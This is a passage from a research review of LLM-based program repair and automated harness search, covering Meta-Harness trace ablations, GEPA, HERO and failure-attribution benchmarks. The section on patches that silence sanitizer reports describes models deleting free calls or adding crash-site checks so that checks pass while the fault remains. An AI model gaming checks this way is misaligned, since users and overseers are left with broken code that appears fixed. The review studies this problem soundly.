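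Wang and colleagues built Kumushi to direct a model's attention to code beyond the crash location. The system generates variations of the crashing input, records which functions run before each crash, and combines this record with an analysis of the source code. It then gives the model the 20 functions most likely to matter, along with the sanitizer report. Wang and colleagues compared Kumushi with Codex on the same 178 bugs that Yu and colleagues used, with GPT-5.2 in both systems.

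Kumushi and Codex did about equally well on automatic tests, producing 152 and 153 patches that passed every test. Security researchers who didn't know which system had written each patch judged that 85% of Kumushi's and 78% of Codex's fixed the cause, a difference that was not statistically significant. For the 144 bugs that both systems had patched, the researchers preferred Kumushi's patch in 68 cases and Codex's in 39, a statistically significant difference.

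This is some evidence that a model does better with information from beyond the crash. But Kumushi's prompt also included guidelines for writing good fixes, which Codex didn't get, so the extra information may not explain the whole difference. Kumushi also cost an average of $4.02 per bug, compared with $0.86 for Codex, and used another 12 hours of automated testing for each bug.

Codex did better on another mruby bug where the compiler produced faulty instructions. It wrote a tool to display those instructions in readable form and traced the error to the compiler. Kumushi's analysis couldn't trace the crash back to the compiler, so its patch only added a check where the crash occurred.

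### Patches that silence the report

A report disappears once the program stops performing the forbidden operation, even if its output is still wrong. For the median function, a proposer could add a line that returns `a[n/2]` whenever the second index would fall outside the array. The sanitizer would then report no error, but the function would return the larger of two elements instead of their average.

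Yu and colleagues found that models similarly sometimes fixed errors involving freed memory by deleting the instruction that freed it. This prevents the use of freed memory, but the program never gives the memory back. Yu and colleagues therefore ran LeakSanitizer on the patched programs and rejected patches that caused new leaks.

Wang and colleagues' experts judged that 57 patches treated only the symptom, most commonly by adding a check right where the crash occurred. Such a check can be a useful stopgap. *CodeMechanic* (2026) presents a system that adds one as a quick way to reduce the danger rather than as a permanent repair.

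A patch can also stop a crash by blocking legitimate uses. Le and colleagues describe a bug in PHP's `range` function, which crashed when it received a number and an empty array. One possible patch rejects every mixture of a number and another type. This stops the crash and passes PHP's existing tests, but it also rejects a number combined with text such as `'0'`, which PHP is supposed to accept. The developers' fix still accepts these combinations, and they added a test for them.

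Across all 112 bugs in that study, Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the crash in 90.2% of cases, but only 60.7% of its patches passed the developers' tests. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4 were 77.7% and 43.8%. Some of the failures may reflect a different design choice rather than a remaining fault, since a developer's test can require one particular behaviour. Even so, an evaluator that checks only for the crash would count 33 of Opus 4.7's 44 failures on the developers' tests as successes, and feedback from it would not push a search to improve those patches.

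Shen and colleagues measured this effect on 213 bugs, chosen because the correct fix was outside the functions on the call stack. The best three agents stopped the original crash in over 97% of cases. Their success rate fell to 75–82% when the evaluator also tried other inputs that triggered the same fault, and to about half when it also checked that the program still handled ordinary inputs correctly.

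## Traces compared with scores and summaries

When the candidate is a harness, the most detailed record of a failure is usually the trace of the agent it runs. A sanitizer can catch a read outside an array, but it cannot detect that an agent gave up too early. Several experiments have compared searches that use such traces with searches that use less information.

The conditions in these experiments differ in how much the proposer learns about each run. Suppose a harness runs an agent on 89 tasks, and one of them is to repair the faulty median function, the target program. The proposer might then read:

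| Condition | What the proposer might read |
|---|---|
| Scores only | The harness solved 52 of 89 tasks |
| Summary | The agent often stops without checking its work properly |
| Agent trace | Every command the agent ran, including tests on arrays of length 3 and 5, after which it declared the task finished |
| Agent trace plus signals from the target program | The same trace, and a coverage map in which the return for even lengths never ran |

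In practice the labels are loose. A proposer described as getting "scores only" can often read the code of earlier candidates too, and one that reads traces normally gets the scores as well.

### The Meta-Harness search loop

Meta-Harness, which Lee and colleagues presented in March 2026, starts from a few existing harnesses. It runs each one on a search set, a fixed group of tasks used to guide the search, and saves the harness's source code, scores and run traces in a folder. The traces include changes to any information the harness stores between steps.

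The proposer is Claude Code, a coding agent, running the model Opus 4.6. In each round it looks through the folders with ordinary commands for searching and displaying files, works out what might have gone wrong, and writes one or more new harnesses, each a single Python file. Meta-Harness checks that the new files have the right interface, evaluates them, and saves their folders for the next round. A typical search evaluates about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds.

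The proposer can build on any earlier harness or start afresh, because the search has no rule for choosing a parent. At the end, the search returns every harness that no other harness beats on all the measures, such as accuracy and prompt length. Lee and colleagues evaluate these harnesses on the test set only after the search ends, and the proposer never sees the results.

One evaluation can produce up to 10 million tokens (word fragments) of records. Lee and colleagues estimate that six earlier methods, including AlphaEvolve, produced at most 26,000. The records don't fit in one prompt, so the agent has to choose what to read. In a ten-round search on TerminalBench-2, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, the agent read a median of 82 files per round. About 41% were source code, 40% were traces and 6% were scores.

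### Removing the traces

Lee and colleagues tested how useful the traces were on text classification. The harness receives labelled examples one at a time, selects what to store, and later builds prompts that help a fixed model, GPT-OSS-120B, label new texts. The labels in the three datasets are the criminal charges in a legal case, the disease that fits a list of symptoms, and the chemicals needed to make a given molecule.

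One experiment compared the search with traces, with only scores and code, and with summaries in place of the traces. A separate comparison used the same proposer model and number of evaluations for three other methods: independent sampling from the starting harness; OpenEvolve, an open-source evolutionary system; and a method using TTT-Discover's rule for choosing which earlier candidate to reuse. The table gives the candidates' accuracy on the search set.

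| Search | Median candidate | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 34.0% | 44.2% |
| Scores and code | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Scores, code and summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| TTT-Discover's rule | 34.1% | 45.6% |
| OpenEvolve | 39.1% | 43.3% |
| Meta-Harness, with traces | 50.0% | 56.7% |

With traces, even the median candidate beat the best candidate of every other search. Without them, scores helped little. According to the pass/fail argument, a search without diagnostic feedback does no better than asking for new candidates from scratch. That was true here of a search that had graded scores and the source code of everything it had tried. Its median candidate scored within a point of the median from independent sampling, and its best candidate was slightly worse than the best from independent sampling.

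This is probably the most direct evidence for the claim of near-random search, but it is limited. Lee and colleagues don't report how much results vary across repeated searches, and a three-point difference between two best candidates could easily be luck. OpenEvolve also raised the median by five points over independent sampling, so scores can help a search find better typical candidates. The conclusion that scores alone gave no advantage depends on how this proposer used them.

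A 15-point gap between medians is much harder to attribute to chance. The search with traces also produced more candidates that beat zero-shot prompting, which gives the model no examples. It produced 39, compared with 26 from the search with scores and 23 from the search with summaries.

Lee and colleagues conclude that summaries don't recover what the traces contain and may remove useful details. Their experiment supports this only for the summaries they used, which a language model wrote. Different summaries might have kept those details. They also didn't test traces without scores, so the experiment can't show whether traces would be enough by themselves.

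The ablation also covers only text classification, and the proposer was always Claude Code with Opus 4.6. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the effect may vary with the proposer, and they think the approach became practical only with the coding agents of early 2026. A weaker agent might struggle to use so many files. Each condition had the same number of evaluations, but a proposer that reads traces has to process far more text for each candidate.

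### What the proposer did with the traces

The log of the TerminalBench-2 search shows how the agent reasoned. The starting harness scored 64.4%. The agent's first two candidates each combined a plausible repair with a new prompt that instructed the inner agent to clean up after itself, and they scored 58.9% and 57.8%. In the third round, the agent noticed that both used the new prompt and concluded that the cleanup instruction had led the inner agent to delete files it still needed. It then restored the old prompt and kept the repairs, and the resulting candidate scored 63.3%.

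Lee and colleagues present this as causal reasoning that only a full history makes possible, but part of it requires only the code and scores, from which an agent could find out that both failed candidates shared a prompt. The traces could add an explanation of how the prompt caused the failures.

The evidence for the diagnosis is also weaker than it appears in the log. The four percentages match 58, 53, 52 and 57 successes in 90 runs per candidate. If each candidate was run 90 times, chance alone could move a score by several points, and the final candidate had one fewer success than the starting harness.

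Good use of the traces didn't guarantee a good repair either. In the fourth round, the agent found runs in which the inner agent had practically solved its task and then spent 30 to 60 steps checking it again and again. It traced the repeated checking to two lines that reset a flag. It removed them, and the score fell. By the end of the sixth round, every candidate had done worse than the starting harness.

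After six changes to the existing steps had failed, the agent left those steps alone and added a command that lists the available files, programming languages and installation tools before the inner agent begins. This became the best candidate of the search. The agent chose it partly because of the six failures, which it could have learned about from the scores.

### Results beyond the ablation

The harness that Lee and colleagues selected averaged 48.6% on the text classification test sets, compared with 40.9% for ACE, the best hand-designed harness. It also added less than a quarter as much text to its prompts as ACE did. Most of its advantage came from the legal dataset, where it scored 45% and ACE scored 29%. It scored two points lower than ACE on the chemistry dataset.

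Another search produced a harness that finds similar solved problems to help a model with olympiad mathematics. On 200 new problems, this harness raised accuracy by an average of 4.7 points across five models, four of which were not used in the search. A standard method for finding similar texts achieved most of that gain, scoring 1.3 points below the new harness.

On TerminalBench-2, the best harness the search found scored 76.4% with Opus 4.6, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA, one of the two hand-designed harnesses the search started from. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the result was 37.6%, compared with 35.5% for the next best harness. But Lee and colleagues searched and tested on the same 89 tasks, so these scores don't show how well the harness would do on new ones. They defend this by pointing out that the benchmark is small and expensive to run, and that others also tune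 their harnesses on it. They also checked the code for details copied from particular tasks, which would catch obvious cheating but not a harness that suits these 89 tasks by luck.

### GEPA and reinforcement learning

An earlier paper, *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), is often cited as evidence that a system learns more from text than from a number. It compares its own method of improving prompts with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. GRPO has a model attempt each task several times, reduces every attempt to a score, and adjusts the model's weights to make the better attempts more likely.

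GEPA rewrites a system's prompts without changing the model's weights. It runs the system on a few tasks and records the model's reasoning, its tool calls and any text from the evaluator, such as a compiler error. It then gives this record, the current prompt and the scores to a language model, which diagnoses the failures and writes a new prompt. GEPA keeps the new prompt for further testing if it scores higher than the current one on the same tasks.

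GEPA beat GRPO by 6% on average across six tasks, and by up to 20%. The tasks included mathematics, following detailed instructions and answering questions from several documents. GRPO used 24,000 runs, and GEPA needed up to 35 times fewer.

GEPA and GRPO differ in more than their feedback. GEPA can add a new rule to a prompt in one sentence, while GRPO has to build the same behaviour through many small changes to the weights. GEPA also uses the language model's existing ability to write good prompts, and it preserves variety by keeping any prompt that is the best so far on at least one task. It might therefore have needed fewer runs than GRPO even if scores had been its only feedback.

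Agrawal and colleagues also compare GEPA with MIPROv2, which is a closer match because it too improves prompts without changing weights. MIPROv2 uses scores to choose among combinations of instructions and worked examples. GEPA's total gain over the starting prompts was 13%, compared with 5.6% for MIPROv2. The two methods also search in different ways, so this is again a comparison of whole systems.

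GEPA did less well in Lee and colleagues' later text-classification experiment, where its median candidate scored 32.6% and its best 40.2%, both below independent sampling. This is consistent with their view that compression loses useful details, since GEPA condenses its traces into short reflections. But GEPA's designers built it to improve prompts, and Lee and colleagues used it to search for complete harnesses.

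### Removing examples from a prompt search

A cleaner test changes the feedback within one system. *HERO* (Lu, Ossowski and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method for improving the prompts of models that write database queries and Python functions. This HERO is unrelated to the system of the same name that recombines edits.

In each of HERO's five rounds, a language model sees 32 programs that failed and 32 that worked, with a report on each run. It writes a summary of what to correct and preserve, then proposes four revised prompts. HERO accepts a revision only if it beats the current prompt by more than one point on average on other examples.

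Lu and colleagues then removed the example programs, so the search had to rely on its validation results. The table shows the share of test problems solved on the first attempt in two benchmarks, one for database queries and one for Python.

| Prompt | BIRD-SQL | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 59.39% | 47.93% |
| After a search without example programs | 59.15% | 50.08% |
| After a search with example programs | 63.55% | 52.59% |

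Without example programs, the search produced no gain on BIRD-SQL and kept a little less than half of the gain on BigCodeBench. The examples may matter less on BigCodeBench because their reports contain less information. Lu and colleagues withheld the messages that compare expected and actual outputs, leaving only a pass or fail and the type of error.

This agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that aggregate results are a poor guide for the proposer, and here the rest of the system stayed the same. But it disagrees with their finding about summaries, because HERO's revisions start from a written summary and still improved the prompts. A summary may be enough when the right improvement is a general rule, such as a convention for writing queries, but less useful when a failure depends on one step among hundreds.

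Including successful programs also helped. On average, the accepted changes repaired 1.91 problems for each one they broke when the model was given only failed programs, and 2.23 when it was given both kinds. Failures alone don't show which parts of the prompt are working.

Lu and colleagues also ran Meta-Harness and got much worse results than Lee and colleagues had reported on other tasks. It improved on the starting prompt by one point on a data-science benchmark and three points on a graph-database benchmark. It fell below the starting prompt on BIRD-SQL (58.2%) and BigCodeBench (45.3%). On all four benchmarks, it did worse than GEPA, which sees far less text.

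The rerun differed from the original experiment in several ways. The proposer used an August 2025 version of GPT-5, which predates the improvements that Lee and colleagues consider necessary. The budget allowed only 4 to 11 rounds instead of the usual 20. The tasks also call for a single program rather than a long series of actions, so an agent's trace adds less to what a score and an error message already show.

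The procedure kept the starting harness unless a candidate beat it on the examples used for selection. The two final results below the starting prompt therefore suggest that some candidates looked better on those examples but weren't better in general. Reading traces doesn't prevent this. But the losses were only 1.2 and 2.7 points, and the standard deviations between runs were 2.2 and 2.5 points, so chance may account for part of them.

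### More reliable or more capable

A better harness can raise a score by making a model succeed more often on tasks it could already solve sometimes, or by letting it solve tasks it never solved before. In *Elicitation or Expansion?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026) call the first elicitation and the second expansion. They reran Meta-Harness with a newer proposer, Claude Opus 5, then ran the original and improved harnesses up to 128 times on each test task.

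The legal dataset gives the clearest result. The new harness raised the single-attempt accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model than the one in Lee and colleagues' experiment, by 25 points. But the share of cases that the model solved at least once in 64 attempts rose only from 53% to 56%. With the new harness, the model solved seven cases that it had never solved with the old one, but failed on four that it had solved before. About 84% of the 25-point gain came from cases that the model could solve with either harness.

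On a single attempt, the small model with the new harness also beat the much larger GPT-OSS-120B with the original harness by 16 points. The larger model did better with 11 or more attempts, and with 64 it led by 60% to 56%.

The traces helped the search find a harness that gets the right answer more reliably. For a task with good tests, repeated sampling may achieve much of the same gain, because the tests can pick out the right answers. Legal classification has no such reliable evaluator when the harness is in use, so a gain on the first attempt is valuable.

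Some gains came from expanding the set of questions the model could answer. In HotpotQA, a model answers questions by searching for facts in several documents. For a question about the producer of the film *Blow Out*, the original harness repeated the question as its second search query and never found the right document in 128 attempts. The new harness searched for the name it had just found, and the model answered correctly 122 times. More attempts with the old harness would not have helped, because the harness controlled what information the model could get.

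Such cases were not common enough to change the results on the hardest HotpotQA questions. Within 128 attempts, the model solved 29 of the 41 questions (71%) with the original harness and 29 or 30 (71% to 73%) with the two improved ones. When Kim and colleagues repeated the search with more hard questions, the model succeeded more often on a single attempt but still solved only 30. The gain was larger on the hard tasks of AppWorld, where an agent operates simulated phone apps, rising from 83% to between 89% and 92%.

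Kim and colleagues also applied the text-classification harness to three new datasets. It did slightly better than the original on two of them with a single attempt, but worse on all three with 64 attempts, by 6 to 11 points. One reason, visible in the code, is that the harness chooses a prompt based on the number and length of the labels. One of its prompts allows several labels, which suits legal cases because they can involve several charges, but the harness also chose it for a banking dataset in which every message has exactly one label.

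Lee and colleagues had found better transfer. Their harness had the highest average accuracy on nine new datasets, at 73.1%, compared with 70.2% for ACE. On the banking dataset, though, it too did worse than showing the model 32 examples. Neither study varied the feedback, so the transfer results apply to trace-based search as a whole and don't isolate the effect of the traces.

### Traces against more attempts

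A harness search uses many attempts at the tasks, and the system might solve more tasks if it used those attempts to look for solutions directly. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, tested this on a corrected version of TerminalBench-2 with three models. They used a system similar to Meta-Harness called Agentic Harness Engineering, in which one agent writes reports on the traces and another edits the harness. Each method got five attempts per task.

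| Method | Solved at least once in five attempts |
|---|---|
| Independent attempts with the original harness | 82.0% |
| Repeated attempts, each using the previous attempt and its test result | 87.1% |
| One shared harness, revised after each attempt | 79.0% |
| A separate harness for each task, revised after each attempt | 85.6% |

Revising the shared harness did worse than leaving it alone and trying again. After the search, the revised harness succeeded on 69.7% of single attempts, only two points more than the original. Wang and colleagues compare this with 82.0% for independent attempts, but that comparison isn't fair because the 82.0% counts a success whenever any of five attempts passed the tests. The fairer figure to compare with 82.0% is 79.0%.

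The five-point advantage of repeated attempts over independent ones is the more useful result for the question of feedback. Both used the same harness and the same number of attempts, but only a repeated attempt could draw on the previous one. The advantage appeared with all three models. So a record of a failed attempt can help an agent solve the same task even when it doesn't help a proposer write a better harness for all tasks.

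Traces seem to help only if the agent knows that the attempt failed. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment without test results, so the agents had only the traces. Independent attempts, from which the model chose one, solved 72.3% of the tasks, and repeated revision solved 69.3%. The shared harness fell to 67.4%, slightly below the 68.2% from a single attempt with the original harness. Some of these differences are small for 89 tasks and two runs, but there was no sign that traces alone improved the harness.

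Unlike Lee and colleagues, Wang and colleagues tested for transfer on this benchmark. They searched on 45 tasks, used ten more to choose the best harness, and tested it on the other 34, where the average success rate was 63.2% both before and after the search. A gain on the tasks used for the search therefore needs to be checked on separate tasks. The result doesn't show that Meta-Harness's 76.4% is due to overfitting, since Wang and colleagues used a different system that made far fewer revisions.

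Harness changes helped much more in long games. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the agent has to discover, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 43.3 with a fixed harness and 77.5 when it could also write its own notes, tools and instructions. GPT-5.6 Terra's score rose from 21.1 to 38.2. One of the tools the agents wrote compares successive images of the game.

In the games, the agents received detailed feedback under both conditions, so the improvement came from having a wider choice of what to change. Wang and colleagues suggest that terminal tasks leave little room for improvement, because a basic prompt and a command line are already enough for most tasks the models can solve. If so, even very detailed diagnostic feedback would not produce a much better harness for those tasks.

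### Adding signals from the target program

AgentFlow, from April 2026, uses feedback beyond agent traces. *Automated Harness Synthesis* (2026), a blog post about the system, lists four channels of feedback: test verdicts, the program's printed output and error messages, line and branch coverage, and sanitizer reports. Liu, Shou and colleagues claim that these signals let the proposer work out which part of a harness caused a failure and why.

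Coverage maps could plausibly help the proposer. If an agent's tests never reached the even-length case of the median function, a coverage map would show that immediately, while the agent's trace might show only that all its tests passed. The proposer could then change the instructions for the agent that writes the tests. It would still have to connect the unexecuted line to that agent, because a coverage map describes the target program, not the harness.

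AgentFlow's main result is 84.3% on TerminalBench-2, compared with 76.4% for Meta-Harness using the same model, Opus 4.6. The 7.9-point gap amounts to seven of the 89 tasks.

The two systems differ in what they search for as well as in their feedback, so the richer feedback may not explain the whole gap. Meta-Harness writes Python programs, and its best one for this benchmark extends Terminus-KIRA. AgentFlow describes a harness as a graph of agents, and it can change their roles, prompts and tools, which agents pass information to which others, and how they coordinate. A checker rejects about 20% of AgentFlow's proposals before they run, which leaves more of the budget for harnesses that work.

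Summaries of Liu, Shou and colleagues' paper describe an ablation that removes types of edits rather than feedback channels. This can show which changes to a harness are useful, but not whether AgentFlow needed coverage maps or sanitizer reports to find them. Testing this would require running the same search with the same permitted edits, leaving out one feedback channel at a time.

Differences of this size are also common on the benchmark. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, finds that scores for Opus 4.6 range from 58.0% with Claude Code to 76.4% with Meta-Harness, and it treats such comparisons as observational. ForgeCode, designed by hand with no automated search, scored about five points higher than Meta-Harness. The benchmark also had faults. The corrected version that Wang and colleagues used repairs 28 of the 89 tasks, including some whose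 instructions didn't match their tests.

Coverage maps and sanitizer reports may not apply to many of these tasks. In one, for example, the agent must set up a web server, and the result depends mainly on configuration rather than on code that an evaluator could compile with extra checks. On such a task, AgentFlow's proposer would have to rely on test results and printed output, which give less information than the full agent traces that Meta-Harness provides.

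## Whether models can find the cause of a failure

Meta-Harness found much better harnesses when its proposer could read traces, but this doesn't show that the proposer understood why earlier candidates had failed. Traces can help in other ways, for example by showing what the tasks look like. To find out whether a model can identify a cause, researchers need failures whose cause they already know.

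Localisation means finding the part of a candidate that caused its failure. Detection means deciding whether a run failed, and repair means changing the candidate so that it succeeds. For the median function, detection is noticing that 3.5 is the wrong answer, localisation is identifying the two indices as the cause, and repair is lowering both by one.

In program search, the evaluator usually detects failures. Without an evaluator, even detecting a failure can be hard. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) had the language model Mistral-24B read records of customer-service agents and judge whether each agent had completed its task. Its estimates ranked the runs no better than chance, partly because a successful run and an abandoned one can end in the same polite message.

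### The trace of the median function

On the array 1, 2, 3, 4, where the faulty median function returns 3.5 instead of 2.5, an execution trace with the values would look like this:

```text
line 3   n = 4, n % 2 = 0   condition false
line 5   n/2 = 2            read a[2] = 3
line 5   n/2 + 1 = 3        read a[3] = 4
line 5   (3 + 4) / 2.0      return 3.5
```

The trace adds the two indices, 2 and 3, and the two values, 3 and 4. Anyone who knows what a median is can see that the function should have read the values 2 and 3, each one position earlier in the array. Unlike spectrum-based localisation, the trace doesn't need passing tests for comparison, and it works for any array of even length.

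The trace doesn't mark these reads as wrong, though. The expected answer of 2.5 doesn't show that they are wrong either, because it is the average of 2 and 3 but also of 1 and 4. To see the error, the reader has to know what the program is supposed to do. Xu and colleagues take this step for granted in their mathematical analysis, where they assume that the learner can check a hypothesis against the feedback.

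### Naming the responsible agent and step

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, tests how well models can locate the cause of a failure in systems where several agents work together. A model reads the log of a failed run and names the agent responsible and the decisive step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest one whose error ultimately causes the failure. The benchmark has 184 logs, 126 from automatically generated systems and 58 from hand-built ones.

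Identifying the agent that caused a failure is easier than identifying the step, because one agent may act many times in a run. With three agents taking turns over 60 steps, a random guess finds the right agent one time in three and the right step one time in 60. In a harness search, knowing only the agent may show whose instructions need work, but not what is wrong with them.

The next table shows how often different methods named the exact step. *FALAT* (2026) describes a method that guides a model through the dependencies between steps, and also reports results for models without this guidance. The first row comes from Naagarajan and Streif, who tested simple rules that ignore the log and always name the first step or always name the last.

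| Method | Automatically generated systems | Hand-built systems |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed position, without reading the log | 16% | 12% |
| Best results in the original benchmark paper | 25.5% | 8.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 by itself | 38.8% | 18.9% |
| FALAT | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| Best published result in Naagarajan and Streif's audit | 52% | 28% |

Since the benchmark appeared, accuracy has roughly doubled on the first set and tripled on the second, but the best methods still miss the step about half the time on one set and more than two thirds of the time on the other. FALAT's best accuracy at naming the agent was much higher, at 68% and 73%.

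Claude Sonnet 4 dates from 2025, so a current model may do better. But size alone doesn't seem to be enough. *FALAT* found that medium and large models gave unstable results across the two sets. *AgenTracer* reports that a model with only 8 billion parameters, trained on runs with deliberately inserted errors, beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 by up to 18.18% on Who&When. In a separate test in *CatchBench* (2026), a frontier model scored highest, but it was one of eight models whose scores were too close to rank reliably with 126 traces.

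The model also needs the right records. Some benchmarks give it only each agent's outputs, without the inputs. *TelemetrySuffBench* (2026) cites an experiment in which complete traces, including the agents' inputs, improved results by up to 76.5%.

### Failures without one decisive step

A low score can also mean that the label is questionable. Naagarajan and Streif checked this on a benchmark where agents handle airline and shop requests by changing a database. After each change, they tested whether the correct actions could still lead to the intended result, and they counted the first change that made this impossible as the decisive step. Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had one.

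In most of the other failures, the agent gave up while the task was still possible. By convention, these runs are labeled at the step where the agent gave up, which is usually near the end. Always naming the last step was therefore right 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of such runs. On failures with a confirmed decisive step, rules that always pick a fixed position were accurate only at near-chance rates.

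Some of the models' errors on these runs came from not knowing the labelling convention. Mistral-Small-24B named the labelled step in 41% of one set of airline runs, and in 85% after the researchers told it to name the point of giving up in such cases.

The share of failures with a decisive step was 2.3% for shop requests and 36.4% for airline requests with one agent, and 87.4% for telephone-support tasks with another. A failed run without a decisive step may still have a cause that a proposer can fix. If an agent gives up too early, for example, the cause may be the harness's limit on the number of steps rather than any step in the trace.

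People don't always agree on the step either. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) measured agreement between annotators on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was 0.91 on customer-service runs but 0.67 on long coding runs, which are more like the traces in program search.

Newer benchmarks deal with this in two ways. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays a successful run up to some point and then inserts an error. As *ReCast* (2026) explains, the benchmark keeps only the runs that fail because of the inserted error, so the cause is certain. It has 12,326 such runs, covering 18 kinds of error. *LongRCA Bench* (2026) instead uses 1,140 natural failures, which average 156 steps and were all reviewed by people. Inserted errors give more reliable labels, but they may be easier to find than the mistakes agents make on their own.

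### Planted faults in coding runs

In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of failure to test how well a model diagnoses coding agents. They inserted a single fault into successful runs and kept the 1,354 runs that failed as a result and received a diagnosis. The model's first choice for the kind of fault was correct in 62.0% of these runs. It identified the exact step in 36.9% and came within one step in 57.3%.

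Some faults were much easier to locate than others. The model found the exact step in 95.6% of cases when the fault was a corrupted tool argument, and in 73.8% when it was a subtly wrong fix. When the agent repeated an action unnecessarily, the model never named the copy labelled as the fault. It also never named the labelled step when a run ended too early, but it always named the message right after it, because a missing action leaves no step to identify. The 36.9% figure therefore understates how useful the diagnoses were.

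Causes were harder to find in natural failures than in runs with inserted faults. On 208 failed runs with human labels, the model chose a labelled step 22.6% of the time, compared with 9.7% for a random choice. It came within three steps of one 39.9% of the time. These runs came from other agents and the labels from other people, so the use of inserted faults may not explain the whole difference in results.

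Re-running parts of a failed run can narrow the search for the cause before anyone has to interpret the trace. Wang and colleagues re-ran selected steps of failed runs to see which were enough to make the same tests fail. They found a shorter version for 78.9% of 298 runs, and the median run shrank from 129 steps to 8. Some of the remaining steps are not at fault and only set up the conditions for the failure.

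They also prove a limit on what a model can achieve by rereading the same evidence. Suppose a tool call failed either because of a timeout or because of wrong arguments, and each cause needs a different repair. Let *λ* be the probability of the first cause before looking at the evidence. The overlap *β*<sub>0</sub> measures how similar the evidence would look under the two causes, from 0 if it reveals the cause to 1 if it would look the same either way. Without new evidence, even an ideal reader chooses the wrong repair with probability at least

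$$\lambda(1-\lambda)\,\beta_0^2$$

If both causes are equally likely and the overlap is 0.8, this is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.64 = 0.16. More careful reading can't bring the error rate below 16%. A test whose result depends on the cause can, for example running the call again with a longer time limit. If the overlaps of *n* such tests are *ρ*<sub>1</sub> to *ρ*<sub>n</sub>, an ideal reader's error rate is at most

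$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\beta_0\,\rho_1\rho_2\cdots\rho_n$$

Three tests with an overlap of 0.5 each lower this limit to 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.05. These figures don't include the mistakes a real model makes.

### Replacing the diagnosis or the feedback

Another way to test a model's diagnosis is to replace it with a better one and see whether the repairs improve. Olausson, Inala and colleagues did this in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (2023). A model wrote a program, explained why the program had failed its tests, and then wrote a corrected version. This was often little better than independently sampling the same total number of programs. The repairs improved when a stronger model wrote the explanation and the original model still wrote the code.

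Olausson and colleagues also asked people to explain 80 failing programs written by GPT-4. GPT-4's repairs passed the tests 52.6% of the time with these explanations and 33.3% of the time with its own. The model could therefore fix many programs whose faults it had not found, although human explanations can also suggest a fix, which may account for part of the gain.

These percentages are now mainly of historical interest because GPT-4 is far behind current models. GPT-4 also had to work from a fixed prompt, whereas today's coding agents can run a program, print its variables and test their own explanations.

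A model may also ignore its feedback and succeed simply because it gets another attempt. *RLEF* (Gehring, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tested this with Llama 3.1 models trained by reinforcement learning to revise programs after seeing test results. The trained models repaired fewer programs when given results from unrelated problems instead of the real ones, so the content of the feedback mattered. Few of the later experiments on richer feedback include such a control.

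Adding an execution trace to the prompt has had mixed results. In *Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs*, Haque, Babkin and colleagues (2025) tested this with GPT models on three sets of faulty programs. The traces helped in only two of six combinations of model and dataset, and they helped less as they became more complex. In *Debug like a Human* (2024), Zhong, Wang and Shang had the model separately check the values after each block of a program, which improved results by up to 9.8%. This improvement and Yu and colleagues' experiment with processed sanitizer reports both suggest that the presentation of runtime information matters as well as its content.

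The more recent *Verifying the Verifiers* describes AutoTriage, which classifies the causes of a coding agent's failures, including defects in the task itself. Its developers tested three models, each with three levels of access: only the text of the run, read-only access to the files, and a full environment for running code. GPT-5.2 Codex with the full environment performed best. Its agreement with human labels was 0.833, compared with 0.929 between people.

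Being able to run code helped some models more than others, and weaker models too often attributed the agent's mistakes to the task. AutoTriage's high score is consistent with the low figures for naming a step, because its task is to choose a category. Wang and colleagues' model was also better at naming the kind of fault than the exact step.

### Evaluators and candidates that report the cause

If models have trouble finding the cause of a failure, the evaluator can do part of the diagnosis. Semmelrock, Strizzolo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve and Optimize by Evolving Code*, built an evaluator called CheckMate for planning and configuration problems. The user formally specifies what counts as a correct solution, and a separate solver checks each candidate's output against that specification. The search runs on OpenEvolve.

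CheckMate separates five kinds of failure:

- the program crashes
- the program stops on purpose because it has noticed a problem
- it exceeds the time or memory limit
- its output is incomplete or badly formed
- its output breaks one of the rules

The next prompt based on that program includes the failed problem, the kind of failure and a suggestion for fixing it. The suggestion can list the rules that the output broke. This goes further than a sanitizer report, because the rules describe the task rather than the programming language. A broken rule identifies a fault in the output but doesn't locate the line of the program that caused it.

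For the hardest of three problems, Semmelrock and colleagues also told the model to write programs that report why they are failing. If a program determines that it is likely to fail, it stops with one of three messages: the problem has no solution, a solution exists but the program's method won't find it, or the program can't recover from an earlier wrong decision. All the training problems have solutions, so the first message is always wrong, and CheckMate replies that the error must be in the program.

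Such a message can reveal what an outside check would miss, like which decision left the program stuck. But it depends on the programmer foreseeing the problem. The faulty median function would never report its indices as wrong, because the programmer who chose them thought they were right.

The hardest problem combines several tasks that engineers face when configuring systems such as railway controls. Semmelrock and colleagues ran the search four times and tested the resulting programs on 79 new cases. The best program solved 89% and the worst 82%, compared with 65% for clingo, a leading general solver. At least one of the four programs solved each case. The researchers did not measure how much each part of CheckMate contributes and leave that to future work, so these results don't show that the failure messages helped. On the other two problems, the search used neither the programs' own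 messages nor the lists of broken rules, and the evolved programs solved every test case.

*Agentic Reverse Engineering* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of feedback. Its system, DIO-Agent, must write a program given only examples of the program's inputs and outputs. The evaluator returns a few examples that the candidate program got wrong, with the incorrect output or error message. Later prompts include this feedback and the feedback on the candidate's ancestors.

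DIO-Agent also starts with easy examples and adds harder ones in stages, and it tells the model to try simple changes before complicated ones. Dong and colleagues removed each of these features in turn:

| Version | Average share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full system | 58.6% |
| Without the failed examples | 54.6% |
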